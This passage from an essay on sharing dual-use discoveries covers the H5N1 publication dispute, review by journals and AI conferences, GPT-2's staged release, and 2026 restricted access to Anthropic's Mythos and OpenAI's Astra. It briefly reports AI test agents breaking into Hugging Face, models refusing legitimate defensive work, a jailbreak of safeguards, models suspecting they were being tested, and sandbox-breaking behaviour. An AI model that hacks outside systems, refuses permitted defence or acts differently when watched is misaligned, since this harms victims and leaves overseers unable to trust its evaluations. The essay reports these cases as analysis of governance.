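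The papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which had also approved the 1918 influenza paper. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, the journals' editors asked for the review. But Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who sat on the board, writes in *H5N1* that the White House's national security staff saw the papers and took their concerns to the health department, which then consulted the board. Either way, the viruses already existed by then. Ehrlich thinks somebody should have noticed the danger when the researchers were designing the experiments.

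In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Its members explained why in a *Science* article, which the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints. They judged the possible harm to be of "unusually high magnitude" and called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. But the board could only advise, as Epstein notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025).

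The scientists and journals still cooperated, though no law required them to. *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced that they would stop this kind of experiment for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. Their cooperation is good evidence that a small field under public scrutiny can restrain itself for a while, though the researchers also chose when to start again.

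The board's plan depended on getting the missing details to people who needed them, such as health officials watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The American government said it was working on a way to do this.

### The meeting in Geneva

The World Health Organization (WHO) worried that the dispute could undermine an agreement adopted in 2011 after several years of difficult negotiations. Under that agreement, countries where H5N1 circulates should receive a share of the benefits when they send virus samples to foreign laboratories.

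On 16 and 17 February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and shortened versions of both H5N1 papers under tight security. They concluded that leaving out the details would not work in this case. Some pointed out that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. There was also no system for giving the details only to the right people in many countries, and nobody had settled who would run one. The group preferred to publish everything, but only after a further pause to review safety and explain the research to the public.

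CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that two participants, Paul Keim and Anthony Fauci, did not support full publication. Keim chaired the American board, and Fauci directed the NIH institute that had paid for the research.

Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP News that the number of scientists at the meeting and WHO's interest in protecting the virus-sharing agreement would both have weighed against restrictions. "'How safe is safe enough?' is a values question for society," he said, and the experts had a stake in the answer. WHO had asked the participants to find a practical solution and leave the broader social questions for later. That made agreement easier, but it meant the group recommended publication before anyone had held the public discussion it also called for.

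### The board changes its mind

The health department asked the American board to review the papers again. On 29 and 30 March the members read revised versions of both, questioned the authors, and heard a classified security briefing and unpublished evidence about the virus in the wild. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific corrections.

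The majority now thought that neither paper would help anyone cause harm in the near future. They also thought that the results could improve monitoring of wild viruses, and that other countries might stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be hiding useful health information. The minority believed that Fouchier's paper would directly help someone who wanted to misuse it. They also doubted its benefits, because existing monitoring was too slow to catch such a virus before it spread and wild viruses might evolve differently from those in the laboratory.

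The members may have changed their position because of new evidence, but they had also lost the option they had first chosen. Ken Berns, a member of the board, explains in *One Study, Two Paths* that no good international mechanism existed for passing on the details, and no agency was willing to take on the job. CTV News reports that export-control laws would have made it impossible to share the details if the journals had withheld them from the public. After the vote, one member said the board would have preferred to keep its original recommendation. At least some of those who voted for publication may therefore have been choosing between publishing all the details and sharing them with no one.

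Michael Osterholm, another member, accused officials of steering the result. In a letter that leaked in April, which MDedge quotes, he wrote that the agenda "was designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He objected that the experts who advised the board ran laboratories doing the same type of work, and so had an interest in its decision. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) describes a point-by-point reply in which an NIH official said that some of Osterholm's complaints rested on misunderstandings and that Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance.

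Nobody who wasn't in the room can settle this dispute, but Osterholm's complaint about conflicts of interest doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith, because the people best able to say how hard an experiment is to repeat are those who do such experiments. A board can reduce the problem by also asking competent scientists who work on something else. Ehrlich makes a similar complaint about funders, which have a stake in promoting research they chose to pay for. She would replace the board with an independent commission and limit the funder's part in its discussions.

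Secrecy damaged the board's standing too. Ehrlich recalls leaks, some inaccurate, and criticism from people who could not have read the papers. Because the members had promised confidentiality, they could not correct the leaks or the criticism.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier worked in Rotterdam, so the American board's approval did not settle the matter for him. On 7 March the Dutch health minister had told parliament that Fouchier needed an export permit to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). According to a presentation on the website of UNODA (2021), the United Nations' disarmament office, the American debate had surprised the Dutch government, which thought an export permit was the only instrument it had.

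Many scientists called this censorship. In April Fouchier said that he would submit the paper without a permit, but he then applied for one under protest. He had risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to The Trench, a website on arms control. The government granted the permit before the end of April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

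Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that scientists should not need such licences. On 20 September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in 2015 (on 22 June according to the UNODA presentation, on 15 July according to The Trench). The appeal judges held that the lower court should not have heard the case, because Fouchier had applied for the licence and received it. They did not decide whether publishing research counts as an export.

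The episode weakens the claim that science's international reach lets it avoid national politics. The board, the WHO group and the journal had all accepted publication in some form, yet one government could still have threatened the author with prison. Such a threat would have been a clumsy way to control the information, since reviewers, officials and the participants in Geneva had already read the paper.

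### Why the two panels disagreed

The American board and the WHO group, whose members had been chosen in very different ways, reached opposite conclusions about the same papers within two months of each other.

| | American board, December 2011 | WHO group, February 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Mostly university scientists, with others from biodefence, industry and law | Flu researchers, health experts, officials and journal editors |
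| Countries | The United States | Eleven, including some where H5N1 circulates |
| The papers' lead authors | Not members | Both took part |
| The funder | Its director belonged to the board, without a vote | Its representatives took part |
| Fields represented | Included national security and law enforcement | Mainly the research, its oversight and its publication |
| Recommendation | Leave out the details, unanimously | Publish in full after a delay, with two dissenters |

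Each panel gave the answer one might have predicted from its members. The American board, created to consider misuse, focused mainly on what an attacker could do with the papers. It included no one from the countries where a natural outbreak was most likely to begin. The WHO group had many flu specialists and focused mainly on how health services could use the papers. It let two authors help decide what happened to their own work.

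But membership does not explain everything. Fauci dissented even though his institute had funded the research, which gave him an obvious reason to want it published. The American board later reversed its recommendation, which suggests that evidence and practical obstacles also mattered.

A better panel would have combined the board's knowledge of security with the WHO group's knowledge of outbreaks, and heard the authors as witnesses but kept them out of the decision. Neither panel included anyone chosen to speak for the public. The board's members had written that such decisions should not be left to small segments of government, the scientific community or society.

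### What journals do

Most risky papers never reach a national board. Ehrlich describes editors and publishers as the arbiters "by default" of what appears in print. In February 2003, after the anthrax attacks, a group of editors and scientists accepted this role in a "Statement on Scientific Publication and Security", which *Science* and other journals published. They agreed that if an editor finds that a paper's potential harm outweighs its potential benefit, the editor should change it or decline to publish it. They left each editor to decide how to weigh harm against benefit.

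Few journals seem to have turned the statement into a procedure. David Resnik and colleagues surveyed biomedical journals for a 2011 paper, and 155 replied, about 39 per cent of those asked. About 8 per cent had a written policy on dual-use research, and about 6 per cent of the editors had dealt with any in the previous five years. Dangerous papers may be rare, but editors without a policy may also fail to notice them.

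In AI, conferences fill much of the role that journals fill in other fields. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest, required authors for the first time to submit a statement on the impact of their research. It also consulted ethics advisers and rejected four papers on ethical grounds that year, according to Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Those four papers were a tiny share of more than 9,000 submissions, and not every ethical objection concerns misuse.

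Breit could rely on editors because physicists had few other ways to publish, but AI developers have many. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records the view of Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin that many people who build biological AI tools "don't care about publications" and have bypassed the publication process. They can put a model on their own website before any reviewer knows about it. Strict journal rules would therefore mainly restrain developers who are willing to submit their work to a journal.

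Review can also be too cautious. Twist Bioscience, a company that makes synthetic DNA, and Microsoft discussed the risks at length before publishing a report on weaknesses in the software that screens DNA orders. James Diggans of Twist told the same workshop that reviewers' opinions varied widely with their tolerance for risk, and that the most cautious tended to have outsized influence because authors kept removing material until everyone was satisfied. In effect, this gives each reviewer a veto, and Bostrom and colleagues' model predicts that vetoes will block too many good disclosures. Letting an editor decide after hearing every objection would avoid this, provided she has to answer the serious ones in writing.

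### What AI researchers want

In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had had papers accepted at one of two leading AI conferences. Of the 3,030 people they contacted, 524 (17 per cent) answered. Among respondents, 59 per cent agreed that institutions working on machine learning should review research before publication when it has some chance of doing harm, though only 20 per cent agreed strongly.

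The question described a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing, not a power to forbid publication. Researchers seem to prefer advice to vetoes. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) cites polls in which most researchers disagreed that editors should reject a paper because reviewers doubted its findings were socially acceptable. Social acceptability is a broader ground for refusal than a risk of serious harm, so the polls don't show that researchers would reject every veto.

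Researchers also distinguish between the parts of a discovery. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 84 per cent thought that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22 per cent thought the same about the trained model. A rule that withheld dangerous models but allowed the paper to be published would therefore meet opposition from fewer researchers than the slogan of open science suggests.

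The same survey asked researchers how much they trusted various institutions to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Scientific associations scored above 2, the United Nations 1.74, and the American military 0.73 among those who did their research in the United States. In a separate 2018 survey, the American public gave the military 1.56 and the United Nations 1.06. Researchers would like to leave decisions to bodies like their own community, but the people who would bear the risk might choose differently. This is a reason for scientists not to treat agreement among themselves as a public mandate.

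A smaller exercise found less agreement. In March 2019 the Partnership on AI, a group of companies, universities and charities, held a dinner with OpenAI at which guests played the review board of an imaginary company. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, report on what they call an unscientific sample of 20 AI researchers. Some thought openness was nearly always best, some favoured review before publication, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. The researchers did agree that if the field restricted publication, everyone should follow the same rules. Even people who dislike review have reason to want this, because a laboratory that withholds its work alone can fall behind competitors that publish.

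Concern also doesn't always lead to action. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey, conducted between April and June 2022, of people who work on software for human language. Of the 48 who completed the questionnaire, 77 per cent called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 per cent thought about it often or always. Almost a third took no steps to prevent misuse of their work, and only 37.5 per cent felt positive about the support their institutions gave them. Respondents mostly thought about misuse while planning a project or writing it up, and less after submitting the paper, when they could see more clearly what they had made.

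A sample of 48 people is too small for precise estimates, and people who finish a questionnaire on misuse probably care about it more than their colleagues do. All these surveys predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and opinion may have shifted a lot since then, in either direction.

### Promises by protein designers

In March 2024 more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins published voluntary commitments, and others signed later. They promised to avoid research likely to do more harm than good, and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The second promise has the advantage of not requiring anyone to recognise a dangerous paper.

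The commitments did not create an inspector or a penalty, and there seems to be no public audit of whether the signatories have kept them. The best available evidence about restraint in the field comes from individual companies. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which develops AI models of proteins, told the National Academies' workshop that before releasing its ESM-3 model, the company removed millions of viral sequences from the training data and asked outside experts to assess the risks. The changes made the model less useful to some scientists who study viruses or develop vaccines. Accepting that drawback goes further than signing a statement. But Sofroniew was describing his own employer, and he said it would keep considering whether to include such sequences in future models.

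Keeping the promise about DNA may also protect people less than the signatories expected. Twist and Microsoft found in a test that AI tools could alter proteins enough to get past some screening systems, so a supplier could screen every order and still miss a dangerous one.

One of the two promises is also easier to check. A laboratory's invoices would show where it bought its DNA, but an outsider would rarely learn whether it had given up an experiment because the results might be dangerous.

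## Does it change matters when the holder is a large AI company?

A large AI company can enforce a restriction by keeping a model on its own computers and choosing who uses it, whereas the protein designers could only promise to be careful. The company also employs people to test for misuse, which Collaborations Pharmaceuticals did not do. But a large company has more to sell, and its mistakes can affect more people.

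### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI had few of these advantages in 2019. In February that year it published a paper on GPT-2 but released only the smallest version of the model. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI chose this schedule itself, though it let a few university groups study the larger versions early.

Other people could build the model too. In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the full version and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. The two Brown students released their version in August. Google had given them about $50,000 worth of free computing, which helped them publish a model that OpenAI was still withholding.

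Toby Shevlane, who also co-wrote the paper on attack and defence, studied the episode in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, drawing on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. In his account, staged release depended on coordination, which OpenAI could request but not impose. He concludes that the scientific field gives new restrictions "an insecure footing". AI researchers expect one another to put their software online so that others can check it, and nobody is in charge of them. Shevlane does not try to settle who should govern their work.

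Leibowicz and colleagues report that discussion at a dinner OpenAI co-hosted a month after the first release of GPT-2 suggested that review could at best delay publication, perhaps by a few months or years. A delay is useful if somebody uses it to prepare. With GPT-2, it was hard to say who should prepare, since no fix stops readers from believing fake news.

OpenAI instead kept the next model, GPT-3, on its own computers and let users send it requests over the internet. Training a copy would have cost far more than $50,000. A large company has an advantage here, because when few others can afford to build a similar model, it has fewer people to persuade to withhold theirs.

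### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 OpenAI's competitor Anthropic used the same arrangement for Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic offered the model to eleven named partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

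Anyone could therefore read that the model had this ability and how Anthropic had tested it. The partners could also use the model, but it stayed on computers run by Anthropic and the large cloud companies.

Anthropic set the criteria for choosing partners. When it added about 150 organisations in June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that a successful attack on the software of any of them could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. These criteria are a sensible way to protect the most people with a few places, but they favour organisations that are already large. A town waterworks running its own ageing software would not qualify, even if it badly needed help.

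The first partners were mostly American companies, according to Newswav's *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model*. The partners added in June came from more than 15 countries. Anthropic did not name them, but Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats a Financial Times list of fifteen countries, none of them in Africa or Latin America: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain, eight other countries in western Europe, India, Japan and South Korea.

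The restriction also failed in a small way on the day Anthropic announced the programme, when a few members of a private online forum got into Mythos, as Lowenkron and Anderson (2026) report in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*. Urbina's encrypted file on an unconnected computer was much easier to guard than a service that 50 organisations use over the internet.

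### The White House objects

In late April, Anthropic had already proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, but White House officials told the company they opposed the plan. They were concerned about security, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Some also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the added organisations without hampering the government's own use of the model.

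The second reason is a customer's concern that wider access would leave less computing capacity for the government, which is unrelated to misuse. The National Security Agency was among those with access, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. The agency had once kept a Windows flaw secret for more than five years. Because it breaks into foreign computers, it might prefer that fewer people could find the flaws it uses, though there is no evidence that this influenced the White House.

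Different parts of the government also had different aims. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk while other agencies were using its model. In June, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that technology officials at federal agencies still had no clear direction on how to get the model. By then, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic had added its 150 organisations, more than twice as many as it had proposed in April.

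### A government overrides the company

On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had safeguards that blocked dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went to a few Glasswing partners.

Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described the order as unprecedented.

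The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found one for Fable 5. Amazon and other companies had warned that both models were vulnerable, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that officials had given no details of their concern in writing, and that the technique had revealed only minor flaws that other companies' models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

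Anthropic had an incentive to call the jailbreak minor, and most of the public detail about it comes from Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a comparison the company later ran, in which several less capable models found the same flaws. Anthropic also reported that the government's testers considered its safeguards extremely strong. If Anthropic's account is right, officials shut down a service for hundreds of millions of people over something that many of those users could have done with an older model.

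On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. According to the German broadcaster DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

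For those few days in June, the US government decided who could defend themselves with Mythos 5, and it chose American institutions. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners when the controls ended. Neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department has a mandate from a hospital in Belgium, but in this case Anthropic's list was more international.

The order also casts doubt on Armstrong's view that small companies need to worry less because governments can take their products off the market more easily. Anthropic was one of the most valuable private companies in the world, and officials stopped its newest product with one letter. They could do so because Fable ran on computers the company controlled. The shutdown kept users from learning anything more from the model, though it could not undo what they had already learned.

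### Astra's unnamed testers

OpenAI made a similar decision in September. Under its own Preparedness Framework, one way for a model to count as "Critical" for cybersecurity is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level. It planned to release Astra to the public with safeguards and to reserve the most advanced cyber work for a small group of testers. Approved members of the Daybreak Blue programme would get access later.

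OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it, and judged the safeguards good enough for release. According to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson told reporters that the testers were responsible for protecting critical infrastructure and included the US government, but the company declined to name the organisations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which industries or countries OpenAI left out. Anthropic at least named its first eleven partners and explained how it had chosen the later ones.

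OpenAI had told governments about its earlier cyber models. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that in April the company briefed federal agencies, American states and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. About 50 federal cyber-defence staff attended a demonstration in Washington. Governments outside the alliance had to wait for the news. Such briefings let governments prepare and ask questions, but do not give them a veto.

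### Who may defend themselves?

Critics can fairly object that two private companies are deciding which firms and countries may repair their software first. Everyone else faces the same attackers without the same tools. Anthropic itself expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools. In June about 200 organisations had them, at most one in a thousand of the number expected to need them.

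In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the attack, but they refused, apparently because the work looked too much like hacking. Forlini reports that it turned to an open-source Chinese model instead. The restrictions had hindered a victim's defense, and no American company could have withheld the model that Hugging Face ended up using.

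Both companies admit that their limits do some harm of this kind. OpenAI acknowledged that its restrictions on Astra would prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). But OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said that without safeguards, the same abilities could make attackers more effective. Anthropic says that safeguards strong and precise enough for general access did not yet exist when it expanded Glasswing in June.

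Anthropic's better reply is that its partners' fixes protect other people. If Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, a clinic in Malawi that uses the same software benefits even if it has never heard of Mythos. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, so the delay gave defenders flaws to work on, unlike the delay with GPT-2. But a fix helps the clinic only if somebody installs it, and Anthropic concedes that checking, reporting and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. The partners' fixes also don't help with software that only one hospital or ministry uses.

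A second reply is that the favouritism is temporary. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Only three months later, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical. A head start this short is easier to defend than a permanent monopoly, provided the holder widens access before attackers catch up.

Anthropic has considerably widened access to Claude Mythos 5. In August it began letting business customers scan their own code with the model through a separate product, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The customer receives a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot give the model other instructions. This is a good form of tiered access because a waterworks can get the repairs it needs, while a criminal with a stolen password would get little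 beyond the same list. The customer must still own the code and pay for the scan.

By November, organisations could apply for direct access to a newer version, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, through one programme for security teams and another for life scientists. OpenAI had worked this way for longer, and in April was already opening a cyber model to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. The company controls access with identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved use and legal declarations, as it sets out in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

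Applications are fairer than invitations because a firm that Anthropic has never heard of can apply. But Anthropic still writes the rules and judges the applications. National preference also remains. On 30 November, in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), Anthropic announced that verified American public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 on a cloud service reserved for such customers.

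### Four differences between a small holder and a large one

The table compares Ekins's company with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

| | Small research firm | Large AI company | Does size help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the danger | No assessment before the experiment | Its own testers and outside ones | Yes, if the tests are realistic |
| Commercial interest | Publicity and new clients | Sales of the model and of defences against such models | No |
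| Contact with governments | White House call after publication | Briefings and joint tests before release | Partly, since officials are also customers |
| Reach | One list in one file | A service used worldwide | No, except that the company can switch it off |

A large company can test a model for months and bring in outside testers. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat its safeguards. The British institute and METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, also tested the model behind Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Such testers can tell a company what its own staff have missed, but nobody did that for Ekins.

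But the company usually decides what to do with the results, and the tests may be misleading because a model, unlike a chemist's list of molecules, may behave differently when someone is checking it. The new models more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

The commercial interest is harder to correct. OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Forlini. A company that sells protection against a danger its own models help to create can use an alarming announcement to promote its products. It can also benefit from restricting access. David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who speculated that Anthropic limited Mythos partly because it was short of computing power. Anthropic's partners also include cloud companies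 that resell its models, and security companies whose smaller competitors did not get access to Mythos.

Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. OpenAI says stricter security after the Hugging Face attack caused great cost and delay to its research. These costs are hard to judge without knowing what the companies gained in reputation and future sales.

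Better knowledge does not necessarily make up for a bigger commercial interest. In the earlier example, disclosure was worth −1 to the world, and a small firm with a private gain of 0.5 and errors with a standard deviation of 2 went ahead 40 per cent of the time. A large company with the same private gain, but errors with a standard deviation of only 0.5, would go ahead 16 per cent of the time. But if the private gain is 1.5, the small firm goes ahead 60 per cent of the time and the large company 84 per cent. Once a firm's gain exceeds the harm to everyone else, it holds back only by mistake, and the large company makes fewer mistakes. The numbers are invented, but if real cases work the same way, a company's skill at testing is reassuring only if somebody else can limit what it stands to gain.

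Close contact with governments would have helped Ekins, who didn't know who might want his list. That contact is less useful if a company tells officials only what it chooses to, or finds out too late. On 30 June Anthropic promised to notify the American government quickly of serious jailbreaks and misuse. A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't know for a week. This was an incident rather than a dual-use discovery, since nobody at OpenAI was deciding whether to share a finding. But it shows that under any promise to notify, or a legal duty like California's to report incidents, a company can report only what it has noticed.

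A holder with more reach also has to decide more often. Ekins had one list, whereas OpenAI used an earlier model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to find more than 400 serious flaws in the core of one popular operating system. Whoever is responsible for each flaw needs to hear about it before the public does. When the same model found two flaws in Google's Chrome browser, OpenAI followed the usual practice of coordinated disclosure, and Google issued a fix.

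The same company may also hold discoveries of dangers that nobody can fix. Mythos 5.2 is Anthropic's most capable class of model for biology as well as for cybersecurity, and Anthropic vets the life scientists who want to use it. If one of those scientists finds a way to make a virus more dangerous, no manufacturer can issue a patch. The company would have to decide whom to tell with much less experience than it has with software flaws, and its many software partners would be of little help.

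## How could the decision be shared?

An AI company that learned how to make a virus more dangerous would need outside advice, as would the nine-person Ohio firm with its poisonous sheep dip. Sharing the decision could give the holder of a discovery knowledge it lacks, but someone has to settle who makes the final choice and how much the outsiders need to see.

### Five ways to divide control

*Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2007) compares five ways of regulating dangerous biological research.

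| Arrangement | Who decides whether research goes ahead | Who decides whether to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of the scientist | The researcher | The researcher and editors |
| Institutional control | A university's own committee, or the company | University researchers and editors, or the company |
| Joint control by institutions and government | The same, but only in licensed laboratories | University researchers and editors, or the company |
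| Independent authority | Local committees, which the authority can overrule | Local committees, which the authority can overrule |
| Government control | Local committees, which the government can overrule | Local committees, which the government can overrule |

Miller and Selgelid oppose leaving the decision entirely to scientists, even though this would give research the most freedom and most scientists mean well. One reason is that scientists may lack the information they need. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse plagues reported that they had accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. The danger of publishing depended partly on whether terrorists could get smallpox, a related virus. Governments kept secret what they knew about this, so the researchers and editors had to decide without that information.

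Under institutional control, the government would regulate the physical safety of laboratories, and university committees would decide which experiments could go ahead. Training would be voluntary and nobody would need a licence. Miller and Selgelid think this would do too little for security. Joint control would add licences for dangerous technologies, background checks on staff and compulsory training, in companies as well as universities. But a chemist who took the training still wouldn't be a security expert or know what the intelligence services know, and she would still be under pressure to publish.

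An independent authority would bring together scientists, ethicists and security experts with the highest clearance feasible. Local committees would handle ordinary cases and refer the hard ones to it. Its members would have less reason than the researchers to favour publication and less reason than officials to favour secrecy. However, the authority would cost money, and scientists might avoid an important field if they had to finish the work before learning whether they could publish it.

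Full government control would give the decision to the people who know most about threats and are responsible for public safety. Miller and Selgelid reject it because governments tend to overvalue security and extend their own control. A government that kept such research secret might also appear to be developing biological weapons.

That leaves joint control and the independent authority. Miller and Selgelid found no decisive reason to prefer either, and asked for more detailed designs of both. For disclosure, though, the two differ greatly. Under joint control, even if it had covered chemistry, Ekins would have needed training and perhaps a licence, but would still have decided alone what to publish. Under an independent authority, somebody outside both the company and the government would have made the final decision. The authority could also have used secret intelligence without handing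 the decision to the agencies that gathered it, though it would still have had to follow regulations written by the government.

The authority could make researchers less wary by giving a provisional opinion before they start. Miller and Selgelid also suggest other rewards, such as money or medals, for scientists who can't publish.

### Several checks and the gaps between them

Recent writers on the ethics of dual-use research tend to assign responsibility to several levels. In *Addressing the risks of dual use research*, Lev and Keren conclude that responsibility should be divided, after examining the claim that scientists alone are responsible because they are well placed to judge how someone could misuse their studies.

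*Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* illustrates such a division with an imaginary virologist, Dr Ramirez, who consults senior colleagues and then a university committee that brings in an outside expert. The funder reviews the proposal again, and the journal later reviews the paper. Biosecurity writers call this the Swiss cheese model, because every check has holes but a danger gets through only where the holes line up. If three independent checks each missed a dangerous project 30 per cent of the time, all three would miss it less than 3 per cent of the time.

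Real checks are seldom independent. In the article's other example, a busy committee approves a risky influenza study without consulting an outside expert. The scientist, Dr Lin, was worried about the study but takes the approval as a sign that the worry was exaggerated, and a journal then publishes the study without raising the issue. The committee's approval might do more damage than having no review, because it makes Dr Lin less careful.

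The article argues that few if any of the groups with responsibilities currently fulfil them. This may be true, but the article admits that there has been little research on how well most of these groups are prepared.

Responsibility can also get lost when a project changes hands. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that researchers build in one setting and others later deploy where oversight is fragmented. A laboratory's warning to a ministry can get lost in the same way if the laboratory assumes its job ends with sending it and nobody at the ministry is responsible for reading it.

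### A reporting system for dangerous AI abilities

In June 2024 a group of researchers proposed a system to prevent this, after interviewing 66 experts from government, companies, universities and elsewhere. They called it coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, and adapted it from the way software engineers report security flaws. They designed it for the United States, where it would work like this:

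1. A finder learns that an AI model has a dangerous ability. The finder may work for the developer, a testing group, a government or nobody in particular.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, an office that would ideally sit inside the government. Developers of the most advanced models would have to report by law, and other finders could volunteer. Outside finders would also tell the developer.
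3. The coordinator judges how urgent the report is and forwards it to a working group for that kind of danger.
4. The working group, led by a federal agency, tests the claim and plans a response with companies and others who can act on it. If the threat is very severe and pressing, the president and the National Security Council take over.
5. These defenders repair software, improve the screening of DNA orders or take other precautions before the ability becomes widely known.

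The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible. The researchers accept that this works only while attackers either haven't heard of the ability or can't get a model that has it.

The proposal also addresses reasons people might not report. Companies fear that officials will leak their trade secrets. Testers may fear prosecution, for example if they now hold classified nuclear information that a model has worked out. Employees may have signed confidentiality agreements. The proposal would therefore give legal protection to people who report, and let employees report without going through their employers. In one of its hypothetical cases, academic testers find that a new tool for biological design is dangerous and tell the company that made it. If the company doesn't pass the report on, the testers can report to the coordinator themselves.

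The coordinator and the defenders would also need to agree on what "serious" means. The researchers point out that a "high" danger might mean ten expected deaths to one person and a thousand or more to another. They want common categories, like those the American cybersecurity agency uses to decide which software flaws to act on first.

By late 2026 both ends of this system existed in some form. Companies, governments and outside groups tested models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had programmes for defenders. But the United States still seemed to have no office that would accept reports of dangerous abilities from anyone and be required to pass them on. The 2023 reporting order was no longer in force and California's law mostly covered incidents, so in practice the companies chose which officials to call.

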